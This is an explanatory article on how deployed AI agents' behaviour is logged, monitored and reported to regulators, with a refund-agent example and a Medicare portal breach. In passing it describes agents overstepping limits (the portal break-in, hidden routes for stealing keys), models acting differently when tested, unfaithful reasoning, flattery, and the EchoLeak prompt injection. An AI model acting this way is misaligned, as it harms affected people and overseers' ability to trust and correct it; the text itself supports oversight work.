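# Reporting the behaviour of deployed AI agents to outside authorities

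## What an agent's behaviour report is and how one is made

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps with limited human direction. It can use these tools to send messages, change files, run code or move money. A behaviour report describes what an agent did and is written for a body that neither built nor runs the agent. Aviation and health care have long had formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses, but reporting on AI agents is new, and much of its vocabulary comes from a few recent papers.

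### The parties and the documents

The developer is whoever builds the model or its scaffolding, the software that feeds the model instructions, connects it to tools and keeps its memory. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and serves it to users. The two can be the same company or different ones. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4. The deployer matters most for reporting because the agent's inputs and outputs pass through its systems. It can see them by default, though it may choose not to keep them. A bank or booking site that the agent uses sees only the requests that reach it. Some people run an agent on their own hardware and so have no separate deployer, which makes reporting much harder to arrange.

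An outside authority is a regulator, appointed auditor, incident investigator or similar body independent of the agent's developer and deployer. The law determines what it can demand. Any response draws on the activity log, the stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Full logs are bulky and often private, so authorities more often receive a report derived from them. A behavioural summary gives counts, rates or descriptions drawn from many logs. An event report covers one incident or near miss, and the deployer or developer sends it within a set time.

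*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition of "incident" from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Under this definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

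In an invented example, a company runs a refund agent for 10,000 business customers, most of them online shops. The agent handles 1,000,000 tasks a month, or 100 per customer. It can read orders, send e-mail and pay refunds up to a limit. The company must report to a regulator any payment the agent had no authority to make. The clearest case is a refund above the limit.

Suppose this happens once in 10,000 tasks. The company then has about 100 such payments a month, but the average shop has one every hundred months, and its owner would probably take it for a one-off mistake. Only someone who can look across all the shops has a chance of seeing a pattern, which is a good reason to ask the deployer, rather than the shops, for the report.

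### Why tests before release do not suffice

Developers commonly test AI systems before release, and these tests can catch a fault before it harms anyone, which a report on past behaviour cannot do. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why testing alone is not enough. Controlled environments leave out most of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different behaviour at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

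A further reason, particular to agents, is that people often use a different system from the one testers examined. Chan and colleagues point out that after release, users and deployers can train the model further, connect it to new tools, or wrap it in scaffolding that makes it pursue goals more effectively. Two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools, and different instructions can make them behave differently. The refund agent might pass every test with a sample shop's orders and limit. Then one shop connects it to a loyalty-points account, and another instructs it to settle complaints the same day, whatever the cost. No tester saw either arrangement, and with 10,000 customers, nobody could have tested every arrangement.

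The tools agents use have become more consequential. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that, between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of these tools that are "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or execute financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65%.

Knowledge of the finished agent is also split between companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes this split on platforms where businesses build their own agents. The company running the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Outsiders also have few test results to start from, since the survey found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

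Many tests would miss rare faults even if the test shop matched the real shops perfectly. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 refunds would miss it about nine times in ten.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways to obtain it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They present these as options whose drawbacks need more study, and do not call for immediate adoption.

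An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and sometimes which agent. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a bank's software. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it points to one particular agent. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's blog post summarising the paper, describes a deployer that sends a bank a unique ID with the agent's transaction. The paper also proposes attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, with facts such as the agent's permissions, its past test results and the people and companies behind it. An ID on each of the refund agent's payments would leave a record at the bank as well as at the company. An investigator could compare this counterparty record, a record of the same action held by someone else, with the company's log.

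Few agents come close to this. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AIs. Seven publish stable identifiers that a website can use to verify their traffic, while six explicitly use browser signatures like Chrome's so that their requests look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The survey relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour, so it may have missed some undocumented practices.

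Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer can flag an action or stop it. Because agents take many actions quickly, the checking is mostly done by a monitor, a separate automated system that labels the agent's behaviour. Chan suggests flagging payments above a set amount for the user's review. The method works best with clear rules, because the monitor has to decide at once, and is poorly suited to harms that develop slowly. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, where bias might become apparent only across many companies. Some problems also arise only from a group of agents, as when many move money at the same moment and overload a system that could have handled each transfer alone.

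Monitoring does not require storing logs. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging application, where a filter can instantly delete a harmful message even if the company keeps no chat history. When they wrote, some cloud providers already offered certain business customers "no logging" terms, subject to live monitoring for abuse, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

The refund company could work this way too. Its monitor would compare each payment with the limit, count those that exceeded it, and discard everything except the count. The regulator would get the number it needs, and the shops' correspondence would stay private. But if the company later found a fault in the monitor, it could not run a corrected version over last month's tasks, because the records would have been deleted.

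Activity logs let a deployer go back to an action that live monitoring missed, or whose harm became clear only months later, and trace it to the instruction behind it. They can range from a sample or a high-level summary to a record of everything the agent did.

EchoLeak, a case that Ezell and colleagues examine, shows why detail matters. It was a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack, but they do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures might call for different repairs, and an investigator would want the logs, including the model's written reasoning, to tell them apart. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in only 10 of the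 30 agents they studied. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

### From action to conclusion

Suppose the refund agent pays a shopper more than the limit allows. Before a regulator can conclude anything from this, the payment has to be logged, labelled, included in a summary, reported and checked, and any of these steps can fail.

**Action to log entry.** The software may not record an agent's action at all. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that reportedly let users access and summarise files without creating an audit-log entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. A deployer may also log less to save money. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to log every model call,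 reasoning step and tool call of its agents, and that even then it would lack the records that other companies hold.

A person or a monitor has to label the log entry, marking the payment as outside the agent's authority. A monitor with an out-of-date copy of the limit will miss an excessive refund or flag a proper one. False alarms also do harm because people have to review them. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones.

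**Label to summary.** Honest arithmetic errors can enter at this step. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 shops have contracts that forbid logging. If the month's 100 excessive payments are spread evenly, the company finds 80 of those payments. If it then divides 80 by all 1,000,000 tasks instead of the 800,000 it could examine, it will report a rate one fifth too low.

A report can arrive late or go to the wrong place, and both happened in a 2026 case. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. (Chan and colleagues count internal use as deployment.) OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September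 it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the agent's first access. OpenAI took roughly eight weeks to document the breach and another four to send the e-mail. A faster reporting rule would have shortened only the second delay, because shortening the first required better detection.

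The agency noticed the e-mail during a daily inbox check, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to validate the claim three days later. The minister responsible conceded that the inbox was prone to hoaxes. Checking a report also requires that the evidence still exist. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its policies. If OpenAI had deleted the agent's logs after 30 days, they would have been gone before its own review found the breach. There is no sign that it did, and OpenAI offered the agency supporting evidence.

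The authority may infer too much from the result of a check. OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records. How reassuring that is depends on whether the review covered the records where such access would have appeared. The absence of a report is even weaker evidence that nothing happened. Services Australia received no notice from OpenAI about the portal throughout July and August, although the breach had already happened.

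### Who writes the report

A report can combine material from the deployer's staff, a monitor and the agent, and an authority needs to know which of them produced each part.

The deployer's staff can explain the context and interpret strange log entries, but they also decide what to investigate and when to send the result. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders, and so does a deployer that could lose customers. On 16 September 2026, six days after its e-mail to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases that affect a third party, on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A company can have sound security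 reasons to withhold the details of a weakness until its owner has repaired it, but the company whose agent caused the problem still controls the timing.

A monitor can apply one rule to all 1,000,000 refund tasks, more than any staff could read. It produces a label or a count with little explanation, and it checks only what the rule covers. If the rule compares refund amounts with the limit, the monitor won't flag a refund of the right amount sent to the wrong person. If the deployer wrote the rule, the count also reflects the deployer's judgement.

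The agent can also write a self-report, an account of its own behaviour. A self-report is easy to produce and may give a reason for an action, which a bare log entry does not. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced its action. A mistake by the agent can make the report just as misleading. If the refund agent misreads a limit of 50 dollars as 500 and pays out 300, it will probably report the payment as within its authority, because the same misreading affects the report.

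## What authorities can already demand

A company may have a legal duty to keep logs of what an agent did, hand them to an authority on request, report serious events by a deadline, or send routine statistics about ordinary behaviour. Few existing rules mention agents. Most apply to AI systems with certain uses or to very large models, and many agents fall outside both groups.

### Which agents the rules cover

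The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, distinguishes between a "provider", which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system in its own work. In the refund example, the company that sells the agent would be the provider. Each of the 10,000 shops would probably be a deployer, even though the agent runs on the company's servers and the shops hold few records of it.

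Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, plus systems intended for use in eight listed areas, including education, hiring and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because the classification depends on intended use. An agent's tools and permissions have little effect on it. Uses can also be hard to classify. The paper cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The refund agent would probably escape these duties because paying refunds is in none of the eight areas, but an agent that screens job applicants would be covered.

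The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build chatbots and agents. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties fall on the company that built the model, regardless of what agents its customers build with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act likewise place their heaviest duties on large developers of the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a smaller company with a very capable agent can fall outside both state laws.

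The European Union changed the Act's dates in July 2026, so older guides are now wrong about them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the core high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities.

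Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover systems that reach the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often give an agent a new underlying model or new tools, and the regulation does not specify which of these changes count as significant. This could determine whether a hiring agent launched in 2026 ever comes under the high-risk rules.

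### Keeping logs

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to spotting risks, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

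Article 12 has no such list for a hiring agent. It does not specify whether the log must contain each tool call, the instructions the agent received or the model's written reasoning, though draft logging standards may fill in some of this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such a log would not show. This argument fits the purposes in Article 12 well, but the article requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider could argue that a less detailed log is enough.

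The rules are clearer about how long logs must be kept. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Logs kept that long would still exist after a discovery as late as OpenAI's in the Medicare portal case. If the agent were high-risk, a contract that forbids logging, like those of 2,000 shops in the refund example, would be hard to reconcile with these articles.

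None of this will apply in December 2026, because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act, shows no change to the wording of Article 12. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. That rule predates modern agents, and a network log may show that a connection took place without showing what an agent was trying to do.

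Singapore has chosen guidance rather than legislation, and its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends monitoring and logging but is not binding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a conference that Singapore organised. Its companion report on agents includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. The main document describes itself as "not a policy document", so an authority could use it to judge good practice but not to demand logs.

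### Handing records over

Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to answer an authority's reasoned request for information. The text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 21*, extends this duty to automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the refund company held the logs itself, it could not refuse because they belonged to its customers. A provider whose customers ran the agent on their own machines might have no logs to hand over. The article sets no deadline for answering, and it too will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

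Another route will be open in December 2026. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. OpenAI would therefore answer to the AI Office for an agent it built on its own model and offered in the EU. The refund company would answer to a national authority if it builds on someone else's model.

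The Office can send a company a "simple request", which the company need not answer, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The Office can also issue a formal decision, which the company must answer by a set deadline. If it misses the deadline, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it answers. The Office can also inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system. It can order a company to retain data it would otherwise routinely delete, which is perhaps the most useful of these powers for cases involving agents.

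These powers are limited for agents outside the high-risk group. The Office may order information to be retained only if it needs that information to check compliance with the Act, and the Act imposes few duties for most of these agents. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. An official who only wanted to know how often a shopping agent overspends would have a weak legal basis for requesting that information.

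Elsewhere the powers are less specific to agents. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to cooperate with inspections and provide necessary technical and data support. California's SB 53 does not give the state office that receives incident reports a comparable right to demand an agent's logs, although prosecutors and courts can still use their ordinary powers to obtain evidence.

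### Reporting serious events

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the member state where it occurred, or to the AI Office for systems that the Office supervises. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
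- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider normally has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. A company that needs longer to investigate can send an incomplete report first.

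Agents complicate both parts. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a harmful outcome may result from the model, an outside tool and the deployment settings together, with the relevant records spread across several companies. Each company may be slow to conclude that its own system was the cause. The place of an incident can be just as unclear when an agent works online. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a provider that does not know the exact place uses the deployer's business location.

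After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. It does not need the authority's permission, but having to give notice first could be awkward for a company that wants to correct a faulty agent the same day. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives product recalls as one possibility.

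Article 73's reporting duty is unlikely to have any practical effect in December 2026. Formally, it has applied since 2 August, because the Omnibus did not postpone its chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems will not apply until December 2027. Any such system already in use by December 2026 will also have reached the market before the cut-off, so the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. This is the plain reading, and the Commission or a court could take a different view.

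Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the largest models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show compliance, sets deadlines. After becoming aware that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must update the Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

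California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as catastrophic harm or as theft of, tampering with, or loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

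New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators at most four hours to report an incident above a set level of seriousness. An agent's break-in might qualify if it disrupted a Chinese network or exposed its data, but an agent's payment to the wrong person probably would not.

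### The Medicare portal case under these clocks

In the Medicare portal case, a reporting deadline would depend heavily on which event it was counted from. The agent first accessed the portal on 18 June (19 June according to Information Age), OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, and it sent its e-mail on 10 September.

Under all four rules in the table below, the time limit for reporting begins when the company learns of the event, so none would have begun in June. The table shows the latest dates for a report if OpenAI first knew on 12 August. These dates illustrate how the rules work and do not imply that OpenAI breached any of them.

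| Rule | Time limit | Last day | Who would receive the report | Why the rule might not cover the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | A state office | Not yet in force; narrow definition of an incident |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | AI Office | The breach was in Australia, and the model may not have been on the EU market |
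| EU AI Act, Article 73, general limit | 15 days | 27 August | A national authority or the AI Office | Covers only high-risk systems on the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services | No known death, injury or catastrophic harm |

The notice came 29 days after 12 August, two weeks later than the longest of these limits allowed. If someone at OpenAI had recognised the breach before the security team documented it, each deadline would have been earlier. Companies therefore need to record when a reviewer first noticed something and when the company accepted that its agent was responsible. Otherwise an authority has little basis for disputing the starting date.

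OpenAI may have learned of the breach and of the model's involvement at nearly the same time. It found the breach by reviewing its own agents' records, so it could connect the intrusion to an agent as soon as it understood those records. Services Australia, by contrast, might have seen a strange login in June without any sign that an AI system was behind it. If a reporting deadline starts only when someone learns that a model was involved, it depends heavily on whoever holds the agent's logs.

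None of the four rules would have required a report to Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento might have passed the news on, but the rules' deadlines do not cover this. Laws on personal-data breaches usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify others, but in this case that organisation did not know about the break-in.

### Routine statistics

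A reporting deadline has no effect until someone notices a problem. To find problems earlier, an authority might want regular figures on what agents do, including small failures that no company would report individually, such as the refund agent's 100 excessive payments a month. Even if that agent were high-risk, a refund of 80 dollars instead of 50 would hardly be "serious harm to property", so the authority could receive no reports under Article 73 while the fault continued.

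None of the AI laws described above requires a company to send such figures to an authority. Article 72 of the AI Act comes close by requiring providers of high-risk systems to systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, but the data stay with the provider unless an authority requests them. The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this change gives providers more flexibility. Two companies with similar hiring agents could therefore collect figures that no authority can compare.

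SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report regularly to the Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, they must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Internal use would include an agent like the one in the Medicare case. But the summary need not include how many tasks the company's agents performed or how often they exceeded their permissions.

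Content moderation law provides a model for requiring routine figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. These reports cover systems that remove posts rather than agents that spend money, but the law shows that a legislature can require a company to count its own software's mistakes. US carmakers must report crashes involving automated driving, but this is a weaker parallel because it concerns individual events.

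Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that periodic reports would be enough, because they think many of an agent's risks appear only in the setting where it is used and change as it encounters new tasks and tools. Yet the AI Act relies largely on information that companies supply before a system reaches the market. Companies can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments and technical documents through periodic reports, which may be accurate when written but lack the most important information by the time an official reads them. Gardhouse and colleagues would rely less on one-off reports and more on "ongoing visibility into how these systems behave in practice".

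An AI agent's behaviour can depend on where it is deployed. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in the company's offices, where a second version performed much better than the first. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same improved system lost over 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. A regulator who read a truthful report on the system at Anthropic would have learned little about how it behaved at the newspaper.

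The criticism applies most directly to documents about risk. A monthly count of actual overpayments would show some of the change that a risk assessment misses, because it records what happened in every shop, but it would still arrive late. If a shop connected the refund agent to its loyalty-points account on the 2nd of the month, the regulator might learn of a resulting fault five or six weeks later, and only if the count covered points as well as money.

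A continuous feed would solve the delay, but the authority would need staff to read it. The AI Office had 125 staff across all its work in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, had 30 for a much narrower set of risks from agents. The AI Office offers senior technical staff between 52,000 and 109,000 dollars, compared with 126,000 to 175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that better rules will not help without more capacity. For an authority of that size, regular counts with a right to request the logs behind any surprising figure may be more useful than live data that nobody has time to examine. The paper is a legal analysis and does not test either arrangement, so the choice between them remains a matter of judgement.

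## Deciding what to report and what to log

An authority can decide what data to ask for by working back from the finding it has to make. In the refund example, the regulator has to find out whether the agent made payments without authority, so it must be possible to compare each payment with the limit that applied to that shop at the time. The log therefore needs the amount, currency, shop, time and limit then in force. Without the limit, the regulator couldn't tell from the log whether an 80-dollar refund was proper or excessive.

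The regulator also needs the total number of payments to find out how often this happens, and the date of the repair to find out whether it worked. The report can leave out any field that doesn't help establish a finding, which protects the shops' customers and gives officials less to read.

This method covers only the questions someone thought of in advance. A routine count of data leaks, for example, would not include the written reasoning needed to explain EchoLeak, so a company has to keep more information than it reports.

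### Five kinds of content

The table compares five kinds of content a report can have, using the refund agent as the example. "Exposure" is the amount of activity the reader divides a count by.

| Content | Question it answers | Unit | Exposure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much does the agent do, and with what powers? | Tasks, payments, tools, permissions | None, since these figures are the divisor for the others | A few customers with very long tasks can dominate the total |
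| Rates of defined actions | How often does the agent overpay? | Refunds above the limit | Refunds paid | A large divisor or a narrow definition makes the rate look small |
| Event reports and near misses | What happened in this case, and why? | One event | Attempted refunds in the same period | Better detection raises the number of reports |
| State of safeguards | Could someone have stopped the agent? | Approvals, interruptions, activity monitored | Actions that the safeguard should cover | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
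| Changes | What is different from last month? | A dated change of model, prompt or tool | Tasks run before and after the change | Two changes close together are hard to tell apart |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, gives figures on several of these. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its Claude models, and on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Anthropic could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it could examine the customers' tool calls only one at a time. For privacy reasons its staff could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

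Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, but its share of customers or agents could be quite different. An agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 chances of entering the sample, while one that books a table in three calls has three. Anthropic acknowledges this effect. A regulator that wanted to know how many businesses use agents for payments would need a count of businesses rather than tool calls.

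The choice of unit matters just as much for reading the study's best-known figures. In the study, 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That share is low partly because the total includes every search and every file the agents opened. Suppose the refund agent takes 30 steps per task and pays a refund from a shop's account in 400,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly tasks. Those payments would make up 1.3% of its steps but occur in 40% of its tasks.

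The reported rate of overpayment also depends on what the company divides by. The agent's 100 excessive refunds a month are one in 10,000 tasks, one in 4,000 refunds or one in 300,000 steps. The number of refunds is the best divisor because the agent can overpay only when it issues a refund. If the company divided by steps, it could halve its reported rate by adding checks that doubled the agent's steps, even if those checks prevented no excessive refunds.

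A rate also needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. "Refund above the limit in force for that shop at the time of payment" comes close. Anthropic's risk scores were not designed to meet this standard. Anthropic had Claude rate each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level, and then averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. One cluster, in which agents built hidden routes for stealing access keys, scored 6.0 for risk. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions with one another, so a legal threshold of "risk 6" would mean little.

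To protect privacy, the study also leaves out any cluster with too few tool calls or customers. This is reasonable in research on general patterns, but in a report to a regulator, the same rule could leave out a dangerous action that only three customers' agents perform.

Event reports supply details that averages leave out. They should also cover near misses, such as an excessive refund that a check blocked before the money moved. Ezell and colleagues' method for analysing incidents also works for hazards, so a company can investigate a blocked refund in the same way as a completed one. Near misses are useful because there are often more of them than completed failures. But if blocked refunds rise from 100 one month to 300 the next, the agent may have become worse, or the company may have repaired a check that used to let excessive refunds through. The number of excessive refunds that did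 go through would help distinguish between these explanations.

Figures on safeguards need the most care. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a human involved. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex goals and 87% for the simplest. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. It may also have missed reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems, which it could not see.

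In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. A regulator that saw only the approval figures might conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising.

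That explanation is plausible, though the interruption rate does not show whether people intervened in time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic argues from these findings that governments should not require a person to approve every action. But Anthropic sells the product, and nearly all the evidence on interruptions comes from programming, where people can test the result before using it, which they can't do with a refund before it is paid. A regulator could still conclude from the study that it should ask for figures on both approvals and interruptions, since either alone would mislead.

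A record of changes, such as model releases and growth in users, helps explain the other figures. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so a report that gave only a typical value would have missed the trend. Anthropic knew when it had released each model, so it could see that the increase was smooth across releases, and it inferred that better models were not the only cause. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. A change in who used the product may explain part of this decline, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

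Sometimes an incident is caused by a change to a system already in use. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI had combined several alterations that each looked beneficial, and afterwards it could say only that together they "may have played a part". In May 2025, one change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A report that listed only new models would have missed the Grok change, because the model was the same.

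### The log behind the report

A count shows that something went wrong but not why. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failures into three groups, each of which requires different records. System factors lie in the agent's training, scaffolding or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use this term for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people.

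If the refund agent paid 300 dollars at a shop with a limit of 50, the payment record alone would not show why. The stored system prompt would show whether it still contained an old limit of 500, and the order tool's reply would show whether the tool had returned the price in the wrong currency. If both were correct, the model's written reasoning might show that the agent overlooked the limit, misread it, or gave priority to the shop's instruction to settle complaints the same day.

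The next table follows Ezell and colleagues' recommendations, with examples from the refund agent. Its third column is for a report on a single incident, and a monthly summary would need much less.

| Log field | Example | In an incident report by default | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and user prompts | The shop's limit, the shopper's complaint | Relevant parts, with sensitive text removed | Full text |
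| Outside content | An e-mail or web page that the agent read | Relevant parts that reveal no personal data | Everything the model received |
| Reasoning traces | "The limit is 500, so 300 is allowed" | Relevant parts, with sensitive text removed | Full text |
| Tool calls and results | The payment request and the bank's reply | The tool's name, version and functions, what access it requires, and results that reveal no personal data | Every call, result and error, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after |
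| Scaffolding records | The check that let the payment through | Relevant parts that are not sensitive | Inputs and outputs of each component |
| Versions and settings | Model version, degree of randomness | Exact model and system version, and settings that are not sensitive | Records of what changed in each version, including training and scaffolding |
| Identifiers and times | Session number, time of payment | Those that are not sensitive | Times, locations, and anonymised user and session numbers |

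The third column starts from non-sensitive material, and the fourth from what someone would need to reconstruct the event. Investigators may have to run the agent again with the same model version and settings and exactly the same input. For a severe incident, Ezell and colleagues would also give them secure access to the model itself.

Some useful facts are not in the agent's log. If an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The paper recommends recording the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the agent uses it. For the refund agent, the equivalent is the amount already refunded on the order. Without it, a reviewer could see a $40 refund under a $50 limit and miss an identical refund from the day before.

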